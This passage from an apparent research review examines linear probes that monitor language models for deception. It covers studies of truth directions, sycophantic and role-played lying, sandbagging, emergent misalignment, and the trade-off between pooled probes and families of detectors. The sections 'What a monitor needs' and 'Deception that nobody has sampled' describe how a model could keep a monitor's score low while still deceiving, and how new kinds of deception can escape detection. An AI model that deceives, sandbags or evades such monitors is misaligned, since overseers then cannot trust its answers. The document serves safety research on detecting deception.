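Liu and colleagues' probe performed clearly better than guessing, though not well enough to serve as an alarm. They trained it on the combined outputs of attention modules from several layers, so their result supports a shared signal somewhere in the model, but not necessarily a shared direction at one layer.

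Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found less evidence of a shared component. They trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Probes trained on general-knowledge datasets worked on each other's questions, but those trained on biology or arithmetic mostly did not work on other datasets. A probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted sum of the six individual probes' directions.

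The paper describes the directions as nearly orthogonal because most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. But sampling error alone can produce a cosine of 0.5 between two estimates of the same direction, so the cosines are weaker evidence of separate directions than the failed transfer is.

Azizian and colleagues' result may not be evidence about lying, however, because their probes had to recognize a model's mistakes, while a deception monitor has to recognize statements the model represents as false. A model that makes an honest mistake may not represent its answer as false, so the probes may have depended on signs of uncertainty, which could well differ between arithmetic and trivia. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows that the failures can also occur within one subject. Probes for medical questions failed to transfer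 between two collections of exam questions, though changes in language style did little harm.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported similar results for five small models. For each task, they took 50 questions, subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and averaged the differences. They used this direction to choose among answers. Most cosine similarities between the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were below 0.17, although a few pairs in Gemma and the larger Qwen model reached 0.25 to 0.31.

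The science direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 percentage points over the model's own probabilities, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 points or more. Style may explain some of that gap, because true answers to TruthfulQA questions often deny a popular belief.

One of their results shows why a low cosine can mislead. In the smaller Qwen model, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 points. The biology direction, which came from a small and noisy set of examples, did not improve it. The low cosine therefore probably reflects that noise more than how the model represents biology.

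### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides of the dispute are right, because a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and many in between. If a probe fails to transfer to another domain, it did not find a general direction, but one may still exist. Successful transfer likewise does not rule out domain-specific directions.

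They tested this mainly on the large Llama model that Apollo Research had used. Their statements covered five kinds of truth:

- definitional: a triangle has three sides
- empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical: whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong

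They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any pressure, then asked again with a user who claimed to be an expert and stated an answer. If the user's answer differed from the model's original one and the model switched to it, they counted this as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user stated the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement. The model gave in on only 8.5% of the questions.

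For "expectation-inverted" lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labeled *true* statements as lies, reasoning that the user expected falsehoods.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of case it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some of Apollo's tests of deception, but their AUROC on the two kinds of lying was only about 0.55. A probe trained on the inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

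A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. This is good evidence that one direction can be enough for known kinds of lying. It does not show that the kinds share a component, because a probe can also do well by adding up separate signals. It also does not show that the joint probe would catch a kind of lying missing from its training.

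The joint probe also cannot be detecting truth alone. A perfect truth probe would rank every inverted-lie pair backwards, because the true statement in each pair is labeled "lie". In both inverted lies and ordinary false statements, the user asked for a different answer from the one given. The joint probe may therefore rely partly on whether the answer complies with the request, as von Klinski and colleagues found for other probes. Agreement with the user can't separate the sycophantic lies from their honest counterparts, so the probe probably uses at least one other signal for those.

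### A cosine weighted by the data

Ying and colleagues also explain why an ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer. It counts all 8,192 numbers in an activation equally, but most of the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100 or 200 directions. A probe's weights along the other directions are mostly noise, which hardly affects its scores but strongly affects its cosine with another probe.

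The alternative is the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

weighted cosine = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa) × (b · Σb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and the dot is the same multiply-and-add step that gives a probe's score. Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each number varies and how much each pair varies together. Without Σ, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

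Suppose each activation consists of two unrelated numbers. Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, so their variances are 4 and 0.01. Probe a has weights (1, 3) and probe b has weights (1, −3).

ordinary cosine: (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8
weighted cosine: (4 − 0.09) / (4 + 0.09) = 0.96

The probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions, but they give almost the same scores because the second number barely changes between answers.

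Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, even though the ordinary cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was near zero. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine accounted for at least 95% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 1%.

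The close fit is partly expected, because a · Σb is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the weighted cosine the correlation between those scores. The second probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there. The first probe therefore does well if its scores are similar to the second's, performs at chance if they are unrelated, and ranks lies below honest answers if they are opposite.

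The weighted cosine is therefore a good test of whether two directions differ in a way that affects a monitor. It can't help predict whether a monitor will catch a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that kind. The results also weaken any argument that infers from low plain cosines that truth has many realizers, but they don't explain away the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

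### Removing the shared directions first

To show that general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues removed them one at a time:

1. They trained a probe on all domains and canceled its direction in every activation.
2. They trained a new probe on what remained, canceled its direction too, and repeated this until they had five general directions, all at right angles.
3. They did the same for directions shared by smaller groups of domains.
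4. They then trained probes on each domain separately, using only the information that was left.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading answers, and the next four directions also worked in every domain. The probes from the last step were mostly accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others. The paper's counts of shared directions extracted before this step range from 14 to 22.

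A direction that works in only one domain could represent truth in a way specific to that domain, or it could be an artifact of the dataset. Another model, Gemini, wrote most of the statements. If it tended to phrase false logical statements in a way that it didn't phrase false fictional ones, the last step would pick up that difference too.

A second experiment looked for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. Ying and colleagues erased everything that a linear probe could use to predict one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. The new probes still did perfectly on their own kind and, as expected, no better than chance on the erased one. They also stopped working on some of the other kinds but still worked on the rest. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results and found that most of the shared information belonged to groups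 of three to six kinds of truth, rather than to all of them.

This result is awkward for multiple realization. Different pairs of domains share different parts, so truth in these models seems to have neither a single realizer nor a separate one for each domain. The number of realizers depends on how much two states must overlap to count as the same.

### Steering along general and specific directions

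Ying and colleagues then tested whether the model used these directions. They gave a smaller Llama model 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. They added a direction to the activations and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

On average, the specific directions raised this measure by 0.05, so the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, so the correct answer became about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. It made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. The effects were larger when the correct answer was already more likely than the wrong one, and they rarely changed which answer was more likely.

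These effects are small, and the test favored the specific directions because most of them came from factual statements and the test consisted of factual questions. The general direction also contained information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The experiment involved no lying, so it does not show whether canceling the general direction would make a model lie less, which would be a more relevant test for a deception monitor.

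### How further training changes the overlap

The shared component can also shrink during training. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to act as an assistant. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages, using probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth and tested on sycophantic lies:

| Model | AUROC before further training | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
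| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

In the Qwen models, the directions for sycophancy and truth moved apart in the same way, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, but the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together. A monitor that uses one direction to detect two kinds of lying in one version of a model may detect only one of them in the next version.

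### Selecting the components that carry over

If a general signal is present but ordinary probe training misses it, engineers could restrict the probe to the parts of the activation most likely to carry over to other contexts. Yoo and Skapars tried this with Apollo's test sets, training probes on role-play and testing them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

They split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the results on the new kind of deception. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone.

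| AUROC on | Ordinary probe | Components chosen with labels from the new kind | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an insider trade | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The middle column shows that role-play activations contain a signal that carries over to both. The ordinary probe gave the most weight to components that did not carry this signal.

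An engineer facing a new kind of deception has no labeled examples of it, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components by their meaning. They had a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to apply in other contexts. The 19 highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the first two columns for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

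The search chose between 7 and 14 components for each of three test sets, and only five components appeared in more than one selection. The components that role-play shares with insider trading are therefore mostly different from those it shares with sandbagging. This fits Ying's picture of partial overlaps better than a single component behind all deception. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses any of these components, and they studied only one model.

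### Personas

Some researchers look for what different kinds of bad behavior have in common. One idea is that a language model produces text by inferring what sort of character is speaking, so it might have an internal state common to deceivers of all kinds. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this on two small Llama models. They had a model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and averaged the activations for each character.

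The main direction of variation among these averages separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the ordinary assistant fell close to the honest group. The researchers built a similar axis for sycophancy from characters such as a flatterer and a tough-love mentor. Both axes worked better than guessing on other datasets, without training on labeled answers. Probes using only the first three components of the persona averages also transferred better between most datasets than probes using the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

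An axis built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together improved transfer between the two behaviors. The sycophancy datasets still fell into two clusters, and probes worked well within each cluster but poorly from one to the other. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters reflect different states of the model or how the axes were built.

### Emergent misalignment

Models fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow task such as giving bad medical advice or writing insecure code sometimes start to behave badly on unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

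*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that this depends on the format of the data. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code was enough on its own to reduce its cosine with the original to 0.46. These are ordinary cosines, with the weaknesses described above, but Li and colleagues also tested the effect on behavior. Canceling the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model made the medical model misbehave more.

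*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for overlap in attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module. In three fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model, three of the five heads most associated with misalignment were the same. Activations from these heads in one version could partly stand in for those in another.

These comparisons are between separately trained versions of a model, so they mainly test whether a monitor still works after retraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to comparing contexts within one model. Nadaf had a Qwen model process the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description. In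 each of four subject areas, the four main directions of this difference formed a subspace. The average overlap between the subspaces from different subject areas was 0.51, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

Nadaf also has the best evidence that a model uses such a shared component. Canceling the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while canceling a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared subspace to the original model made as many as 45% of its answers misaligned. But canceling the shared subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior it was being trained on, so the broad misalignment may have disappeared because the training no longer worked.

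Li and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. In their experiments, fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training data, and behaved better as the distance grew. Models told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. The two studies used different models and methods, so both could be right about what they measured.

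### What a readable general direction could be

A direction may play no part in producing deception even if a probe can read deception along it in many contexts. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. Following the philosopher Harding, they say that an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing, the model uses that information, and the state could be mistaken.

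A general direction could be a common realizer, a state that the model uses to deceive in every context. If so, canceling it should reduce deception in every context, including those not used to find it, unless the model has a backup. Nadaf's experiment is the closest to this test for misalignment. Marks and Tegmark showed that models use a truth direction when judging simple factual statements, but did not show that models use the same direction when they lie to please a user.

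A general direction could also be a sum of separate directions, each of which the model uses in only some contexts. Ying and colleagues suggest this as one reason their general direction was easy to read but steered badly. Steering along the sum would also push the model along directions that don't matter for a factual question, or that make the answer worse. A reader of the summary asked Bürger whether the general truth direction might similarly combine narrower features and so fail on, for example, French text. Bürger replied that this was possible, although the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies.

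Poor steering alone doesn't show that a direction is a sum. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied what determines which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The direction that best separated the two outcomes scored 0.16 on the paper's measure of steering success, while the average of four directions, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.53. A combined direction can steer well if its parts change the model's behavior in the same way.

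Finally, the direction might accompany deception without contributing to it. For example, it might represent that an answer is unusual for the question, without affecting what the model writes. Canceling the direction would then not change how often the model lied. Research on refusal has shown that these possibilities are hard to tell apart, because directions with different meanings can have the same effect.

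### What a monitor needs

An explanation of deception has to identify the states that produce it, but a monitor only needs a signal that rises when the model deceives and stays low when it doesn't. The signal doesn't have to cause the deception, and the deception doesn't have to have the same origin every time. A direction that is only a sum or a correlate can therefore be good enough for a monitor.

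The difference matters when conditions change. A sum covers only the contexts that contributed to it, so it may miss a new kind of lie. A correlate may stop accompanying deception after further training, especially if developers penalize the model for high scores on the monitor. The model can then learn to keep its score low while deceiving as often as before.

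## How one detector and several compare in theory

A direction that adds up several signals can detect deception in every context that contributed to it, but it also adds up the noise along all of them. Separate detectors avoid the extra noise, but each has its own false alarms. A simple example, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, shows when each problem matters more.

### A model of deception in several contexts

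Suppose each number in an innocent answer's activation is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Deception in context i shifts the activation by a distance μ along a unit vector vᵢ without changing its variance. The cosine between the vectors for any two different contexts is ρ.

If ρ is 1, all the contexts share one direction, and if ρ is 0, their directions are at right angles to each other. For values in between, each direction is the sum of a shared part of length √ρ and a part of its own of length √(1 − ρ).

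A probe reads along some direction w, also of length 1. Innocent answers then score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and deceptive answers in context i score μ(w · vᵢ) on average. This average is the probe's *shift* in that context. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random innocent one has the shift as its mean and √2 as its standard deviation, so the chance that it is above zero is

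AUROC = Φ(μ(w · vᵢ) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The formula is standard, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that real probe scores mostly follow bell curves closely enough to use it. The main exceptions were sycophantic lies, which had more extreme scores. Treating a concept as a simple shift also has some support. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that comparing an activation with the two class averages separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as a trained probe did. They studied correctness, though, and a simple shift may describe deception less well.

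The shift in a given context depends on what the engineer trained the probe on:

- that context alone: μ
- one other context: μρ
- k contexts together, including that one: μ√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)
- k other contexts together: μρ√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The last two formulas describe a pooled probe, which reads along the sum of the k directions. The squared length of that sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ, because each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and ρ with each of the others. The sum has a dot product of 1 + (k − 1)ρ with one of its own directions and kρ with a new direction. Dividing each of these by the length of the sum gives the two formulas.

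As k grows, the pooled probe's shift in a new context approaches μ√ρ, because the parts specific to each context average out and the probe increasingly measures only the shared part.

### Ten contexts and one alarm budget

In an example with ten contexts, a shift of μ = 3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a single probe needs a threshold of 2.33, because 1% of scores for honest answers lie above it. A probe trained on the right context detects Φ(3 − 2.33), or about 75%, of the deceptive answers.

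If the ten directions are at right angles to each other, the pooled probe's shift is 3/√10 = 0.95, and it catches about 8%. A probe aligned with just one context's direction catches 75% in that context and 1% in each of the other nine, which also averages about 8%.

Now suppose the engineer runs ten detectors and raises an alarm if any of them fires. If each wrongly flags 1% of innocent answers, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. On a million innocent answers, that is about 96,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector can wrongly flag only about 0.1%. That raises the threshold to 3.09, and the detector for the right context now catches about 46%. The other nine occasionally fire by accident, which brings the combined detection rate to 47%.

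With ρ = 0.5, the pooled probe's shift rises to 3√0.55 = 2.22, and it catches about 46%. The family of ten catches about 55%, so its advantage shrinks from 39 percentage points to 9. The family improves less than the pooled probe because its probes were already aligned with the right directions, although each now also responds partly to the other contexts.

The table also includes an eleventh context that nobody trained on, with the same cosine to the others.

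| Share of deceptive answers caught | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same context | 75% | 75% |
| Probe trained on one other context | 1% | 20% |
| Pooled probe, familiar context | 8% | 46% |
| Ten detectors, familiar context | 47% | 55% |
| Pooled probe, new context | 1% | 38% |
| Ten detectors, new context | 1% | 29% |

When the directions share a component, the family of probes does better in familiar contexts, but the pooled probe does better in a new one. This is because each probe in the family also weights the part of its direction that is specific to its own context, which only adds noise in the new context. An engineer who expects new kinds of deception could therefore reasonably prefer the pooled probe, even though it detects less deception of the known kinds.

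### The cost of adding detectors

With a total false-positive rate of 1% and unrelated directions, the right detector catches about 46% of deceptive answers in a family of 10, 24% in a family of 100 and 10% in a family of 1,000. The threshold rises slowly, from 3.09 to 3.72 to 4.26, because the largest of n noise scores rarely goes far above √(2 log n), as *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* explains. A strong signal can therefore exceed the threshold even in a large family. If μ were 6, the right detector in a family of 1,000 would still catch about 96%.

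Researchers who study human vision have had to account for the same drawback. On an older theory, a visual mechanism almost never responds to noise alone, so monitoring extra mechanisms does not impair detection. Kingdom, Baldwin and Schmidtmann (2015), in *Modeling probability and additive summation for detection across multiple mechanisms*, favor signal detection theory, on which every mechanism is noisy and monitoring those that receive no signal makes detection worse. Activation probes are also noisy in this way.

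An engineer can avoid sharing the budget among detectors if the monitor can identify the context. It then runs only the matching detector, with the full 1%, and catches 75%. Natarajan and colleagues similarly advise organizations to match probes to the threats they expect. But if the directions are unrelated, the wrong detector catches only 1%. In the example with ρ = 0, choosing one detector catches more than running all ten only if the choice is right more than about 62% of the time.

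The best way to combine detectors also depends on how many of them respond to the same lie. Suppose a lie raises all ten scores by 1 instead of raising one score by 3. Raising an alarm when any score passes 3.09 catches only 17% of such lies. Adding the ten scores catches 80%, because the lie shifts the sum by 10/√10 = 3.16 standard deviations. So a group of detectors that raises an alarm only when an individual score is high can miss deception that raises every score slightly.

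### Why success after joint training is not enough

Now let μ be 10, and suppose there are ten contexts, all at right angles to each other. The pooled probe's shift is 10/√10 = 3.16, so its AUROC is about 0.99 in every context it was trained on. In a new context at right angles to the others, its shift is zero and its AUROC is 0.5.

These ten kinds of deception have nothing in common, but the probe detects them all because each signal is so strong that a tenfold loss in its squared size still leaves enough to detect. An engineer who tested the probe only on new examples from the ten familiar contexts would see near-perfect results and might wrongly conclude that it had found something common to all deception. With μ = 10, a pooled probe can cover as many as 18 unrelated contexts and keep an AUROC above 0.95.

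Signals this strong may be realistic. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimated the separation along the best direction at more than 20 standard deviations for every dataset they used. They calculated it on the same data they used to find the direction, so the true values are probably lower. But near-perfect joint probes, like the one they trained on all their kinds of truth and lying, are possible with or without a shared component.

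The same doubt applies to more modest gains. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one question-answering dataset had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROC to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Joint training can produce such a gain by adding up separate signals, so the gain alone doesn't show that the datasets share a component.

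Training a new probe in each context doesn't show how much the contexts share either, because in the model every such probe has a shift of μ, whatever the value of ρ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside the refitted probes' results. The frozen direction's shift in another context is μρ, so this comparison does depend on how much the contexts share.

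### Leaving out a whole context

The most direct test is to train a probe on nine contexts and test it on the tenth, repeating until each context has been left out once. If the directions are unrelated, the AUROC in the left-out context is 0.5, however strong the signals are. A score reliably above 0.5 means the left-out context shares something with the others.

The shared part can still be small. For a pooled probe trained on k contexts, the shift in a new context divided by the shift in a familiar one is

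kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If k is 9 and the cosine ρ between any two directions is only 0.1, this comes to 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, so the probe keeps half its shift in the new context. With μ = 10, its AUROC there would be about 0.94.

If the engineer uses the held-out context to choose the layer or the threshold, the test no longer measures how well the detector works in a new context. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, studied probes that detect whether a question leaves out information needed to answer it. They report results from the best layer for each held-out domain, and for this reason describe them as an optimistic upper bound. A good score can also come from a shared surface feature, such as the same prompt template in all ten contexts, so engineers still need matched honest answers.

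### Directions that point apart

If ρ is negative, a probe trained in one context ranks innocent answers above deceptive ones in another. With μ = 3 and ρ = −0.4, the shift is −1.2 and the AUROC is 0.20.

Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on single questions, then applied them to conversations in which a user gradually supplied the missing details. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and late layers of three of the four models. Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, so the information was there. However, a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages did about as well.

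The theoretical case for a family of detectors is strongest when the cosines between their directions are negative. If the directions for three contexts lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The three directions add up to zero, so the three shifts along any probe also add up to zero. A single probe that detects deception in two of the contexts must therefore score deceptive examples lower, on average, than non-deceptive ones in the third. Three detectors sharing a 1% false-positive budget would each catch about 61% of the deception in their own context when μ = 3.

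This can't happen with many contexts at once. The squared length of a sum of vectors can't be negative, so ρ can't fall below −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten contexts. Some pairs of directions may still be strongly opposed, but not all of them.

### Deception that nobody has sampled

If a new kind of deception lies along a direction at right angles to every detector in a family, it doesn't change any of their scores on average. The family therefore flags it 1% of the time, the same rate as for innocent answers. Adding detectors for known kinds of deception would not help. There is also plenty of room for unknown kinds, since a space of 8,192 dimensions has 8,192 directions at right angles to one another.

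One response is to detect anything unusual by measuring how far an activation lies from the average innocent one in any direction. In the model, the squared distance for innocent answers averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 128. Deception with μ = 3 adds only 9 to that average. For this detector to catch 75% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate, μ would have to be about 20, compared with 3 for a probe that reads the right direction. The detector would also flag innocent answers that were unusual for other reasons.

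Another response is to test each of the 8,192 numbers separately. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares these two approaches for a signal that affects one of p numbers. Measuring the total distance requires a signal that grows like p^(1/4), while looking for the largest number requires only about √(2 log p). For p = 8,192, these are about 9.5 and 4.2. But the second approach assumes that deception changes one number, or very few. If deception changed all of them equally, each would move by only μ/90, far too little to notice.

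Detecting unfamiliar data therefore always requires an assumption about what it will be like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no guarantee for detecting such data can hold for every possible distribution. For a pooled probe, the assumption is that new kinds of deception will share a component with the old ones. Testing on known contexts left out of training supports this assumption only to the extent that future contexts resemble them. Ying and colleagues warn that "coverage is never guaranteed" and recommend training on data as varied as possible.

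A few examples of a new kind may be enough to train a detector for it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples usually helped, even though it made the training set very unbalanced. For spam, adding a few variations of the real examples, written by a language model, helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding too many made the probes worse.

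A specialized detector can lose its advantage when it has few training examples. Suppose only 100 of the activation's dimensions vary and an engineer has ten deceptive examples from each of ten contexts, with μ = 3 and ρ = 0.5. Errors in estimating the direction reduce the matched probe's shift from 3 to about 2.1. The pooled probe learns from all 100 examples, so its shift falls only from 2.2 to about 2.0. The two probes are almost equally good, and the pooled probe doesn't have to split the alarm budget with other probes.

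### What the model leaves out

Real activations have correlated noise, which can change how directions relate to one another. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the noise has a correlation of 0.8. Deception adds 3 to the first number in one context and 3 to the second in another. The two shifts are at right angles, so their plain cosine is zero. But the best probe for the first context has weights (1, −0.8), because it uses the second number to cancel noise in the first. The noise in the probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so deception raises the score by 3/0.6 = 5 standard deviations in the first context. In the second, deception lowers it by 2.4/0.6 = 4 standard deviations, so the probe almost always scores a deceptive answer below an honest one.

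The formulas still work if engineers first rescale the activations so that the noise is uncorrelated. In this example, rescaling changes μ from 3 to 5 and ρ from 0 to −0.8. The ρ in the model is therefore a cosine between rescaled directions, and researchers can't simply replace it with the unrescaled cosines they often report.

The model also assumes that all contexts are equally common. If one context accounted for 91% of deception and the other nine for 1% each, a single probe for the common context would catch 68% of all deception when μ = 3 and ρ = 0, while the family of ten would catch 47%. An engineer might still choose the family if the rare kinds of deception were the most dangerous, or might give the more important detectors a larger share of the alarm budget.

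Scores for innocent answers may also differ between contexts. If all scores are 1 point higher in a new context, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%. Kamiński and colleagues saw an extreme case in two models when they tested a probe on domains it had not been trained on. It flagged 94 to 99% of mathematics questions and none of the questions about a passage of text, although half of each set were unanswerable. Within most datasets, the probe still ranked the questions better than chance.

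Finally, deception may not shift the average activation. If it moves the activation by +3 along a direction in half the cases and by −3 in the other half, the average shift is zero, and a probe trained on class averages can't detect it. Two detectors pointing in opposite directions, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, would catch about 66% of cases. One detector that ignored the sign of the score would catch the same share. More complicated patterns may need a monitor that combines several numbers nonlinearly. Such a monitor needs more training examples and has more ways to learn something other than deception.

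## How broad and specialised detectors have performed

In theory, specialized detectors do better on familiar kinds of deception, while a pooled probe can do better on new ones. Natarajan and colleagues tested specialized probes on Gemma 2 9B using ten datasets, including Apollo Research's tests, MASK and parts of Liars' Bench.

### Sixteen probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Researchers took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies, forgery, concealment and partial truths. For each kind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive. The researchers trained all the probes on the same factual statements and varied only the instructions before them. The default probe used Apollo's pair, which contrasts an honest person with a deceptive one.

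| Probe | Mean AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The researchers chose the best single probe using 150 labeled answers kept out of the tests. For the last row, they ran every specialized probe on each dataset and reported the highest score. A company would get that result only if it knew in advance which probe to use for each dataset.

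Choosing the highest score after testing also exaggerates the benefit. If 16 probes are equally good and their measured AUROCs have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the 16 will be about 0.05 too high on average.

Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, found the best probe on one half, and checked whether it was also the best on the other. It was 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So some probes do suit some datasets better, although the ranking was unstable where all the probes did badly.

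The gains from specialised probes were very uneven. On the "convincing game" from Liars' Bench, the default probe had an AUROC of 0.984 and the best specialised probe had 0.985. On MASK's questions about known facts, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. That dataset alone accounts for about 30% of the average gain, but 0.697 is still too low for a useful alarm.

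Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that success may come from quirks in the data. Still, an engineer with enough labeled examples to choose among 16 probes could train a new probe on those examples, and it might do much better than any of the 16.

### When the type is known in advance

Matching is more useful if an engineer can do it without labeled examples from the new setting. To test whether this works, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds by telling the model either to engage in that kind of deception or not to. The matched probe ranked among the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the default probe in 12 of 16.

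The name of a deception type helps predict which probe will work. But the new datasets also used instructions, which asked for the same behavior as the training instructions in different words. A probe for forgery may therefore be better at detecting an instruction to forge than forgery by a model that nobody told to forge. Many of the other probes also did well on several of these datasets, including forgery, evasion and hoaxes, which suggests that part of what the probes detect is common to many kinds of deception.

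The correlations between the probes' scores point the same way. The 16 probes fell into four groups:

| Probes | Typical correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | (one probe) |

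Seven control probes, for behaviors such as joking and role-play, formed a fifth group.

The training method makes some grouping of the probes likely. Every pair of instructions contrasts honesty with some form of dishonesty, and the statements that follow are the same. The difference in activations should therefore contain a part shared by all dishonest instructions and a part specific to each kind of dishonesty. If the shared part is large, two probes with different names will give similar scores. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 prompts are different ways of reaching a smaller number of "deceptive intent" directions.

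The correlations could also come from differences between the datasets, because the researchers calculated them over pooled samples from all ten. Two probes that both score role-play answers higher than multiple-choice answers would correlate even if they flagged different role-play answers as deceptive.

If the groups are real, a family may need about four detectors instead of 16, and each would get a larger share of the alarm budget. The second group looks most useful because it contains the best probe for MASK's known facts, the best probe for sandbagging, and the overt-lie probe, which did not flag the truthful answer about Boeing that the default probe had flagged.

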